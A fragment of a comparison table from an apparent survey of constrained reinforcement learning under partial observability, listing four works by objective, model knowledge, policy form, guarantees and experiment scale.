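| Zaccaria and colleagues | limit on expected discounted cost; reward | unknown | based on a window of recent readings and actions | bounds on average lost reward and violation, under filter stability | 7 × 7 grid |
| Suilen and colleagues | reaching a target with threshold, or limit on expected cost | known within intervals | memoryless, randomized | every returned policy meets the threshold for all models in the intervals | 175,861 states |
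| Wang and colleagues | iLTL, about beliefs; reward | described as unknown, but needed for the belief | based on the belief and the automaton state | convergence stated, but the proof has a gap | none |
| Cho and colleagues | inferred from demonstrations; reward | unknown, but the state is visible | based on the state and the automaton state | none for satisfaction | robot arm inserting a peg |
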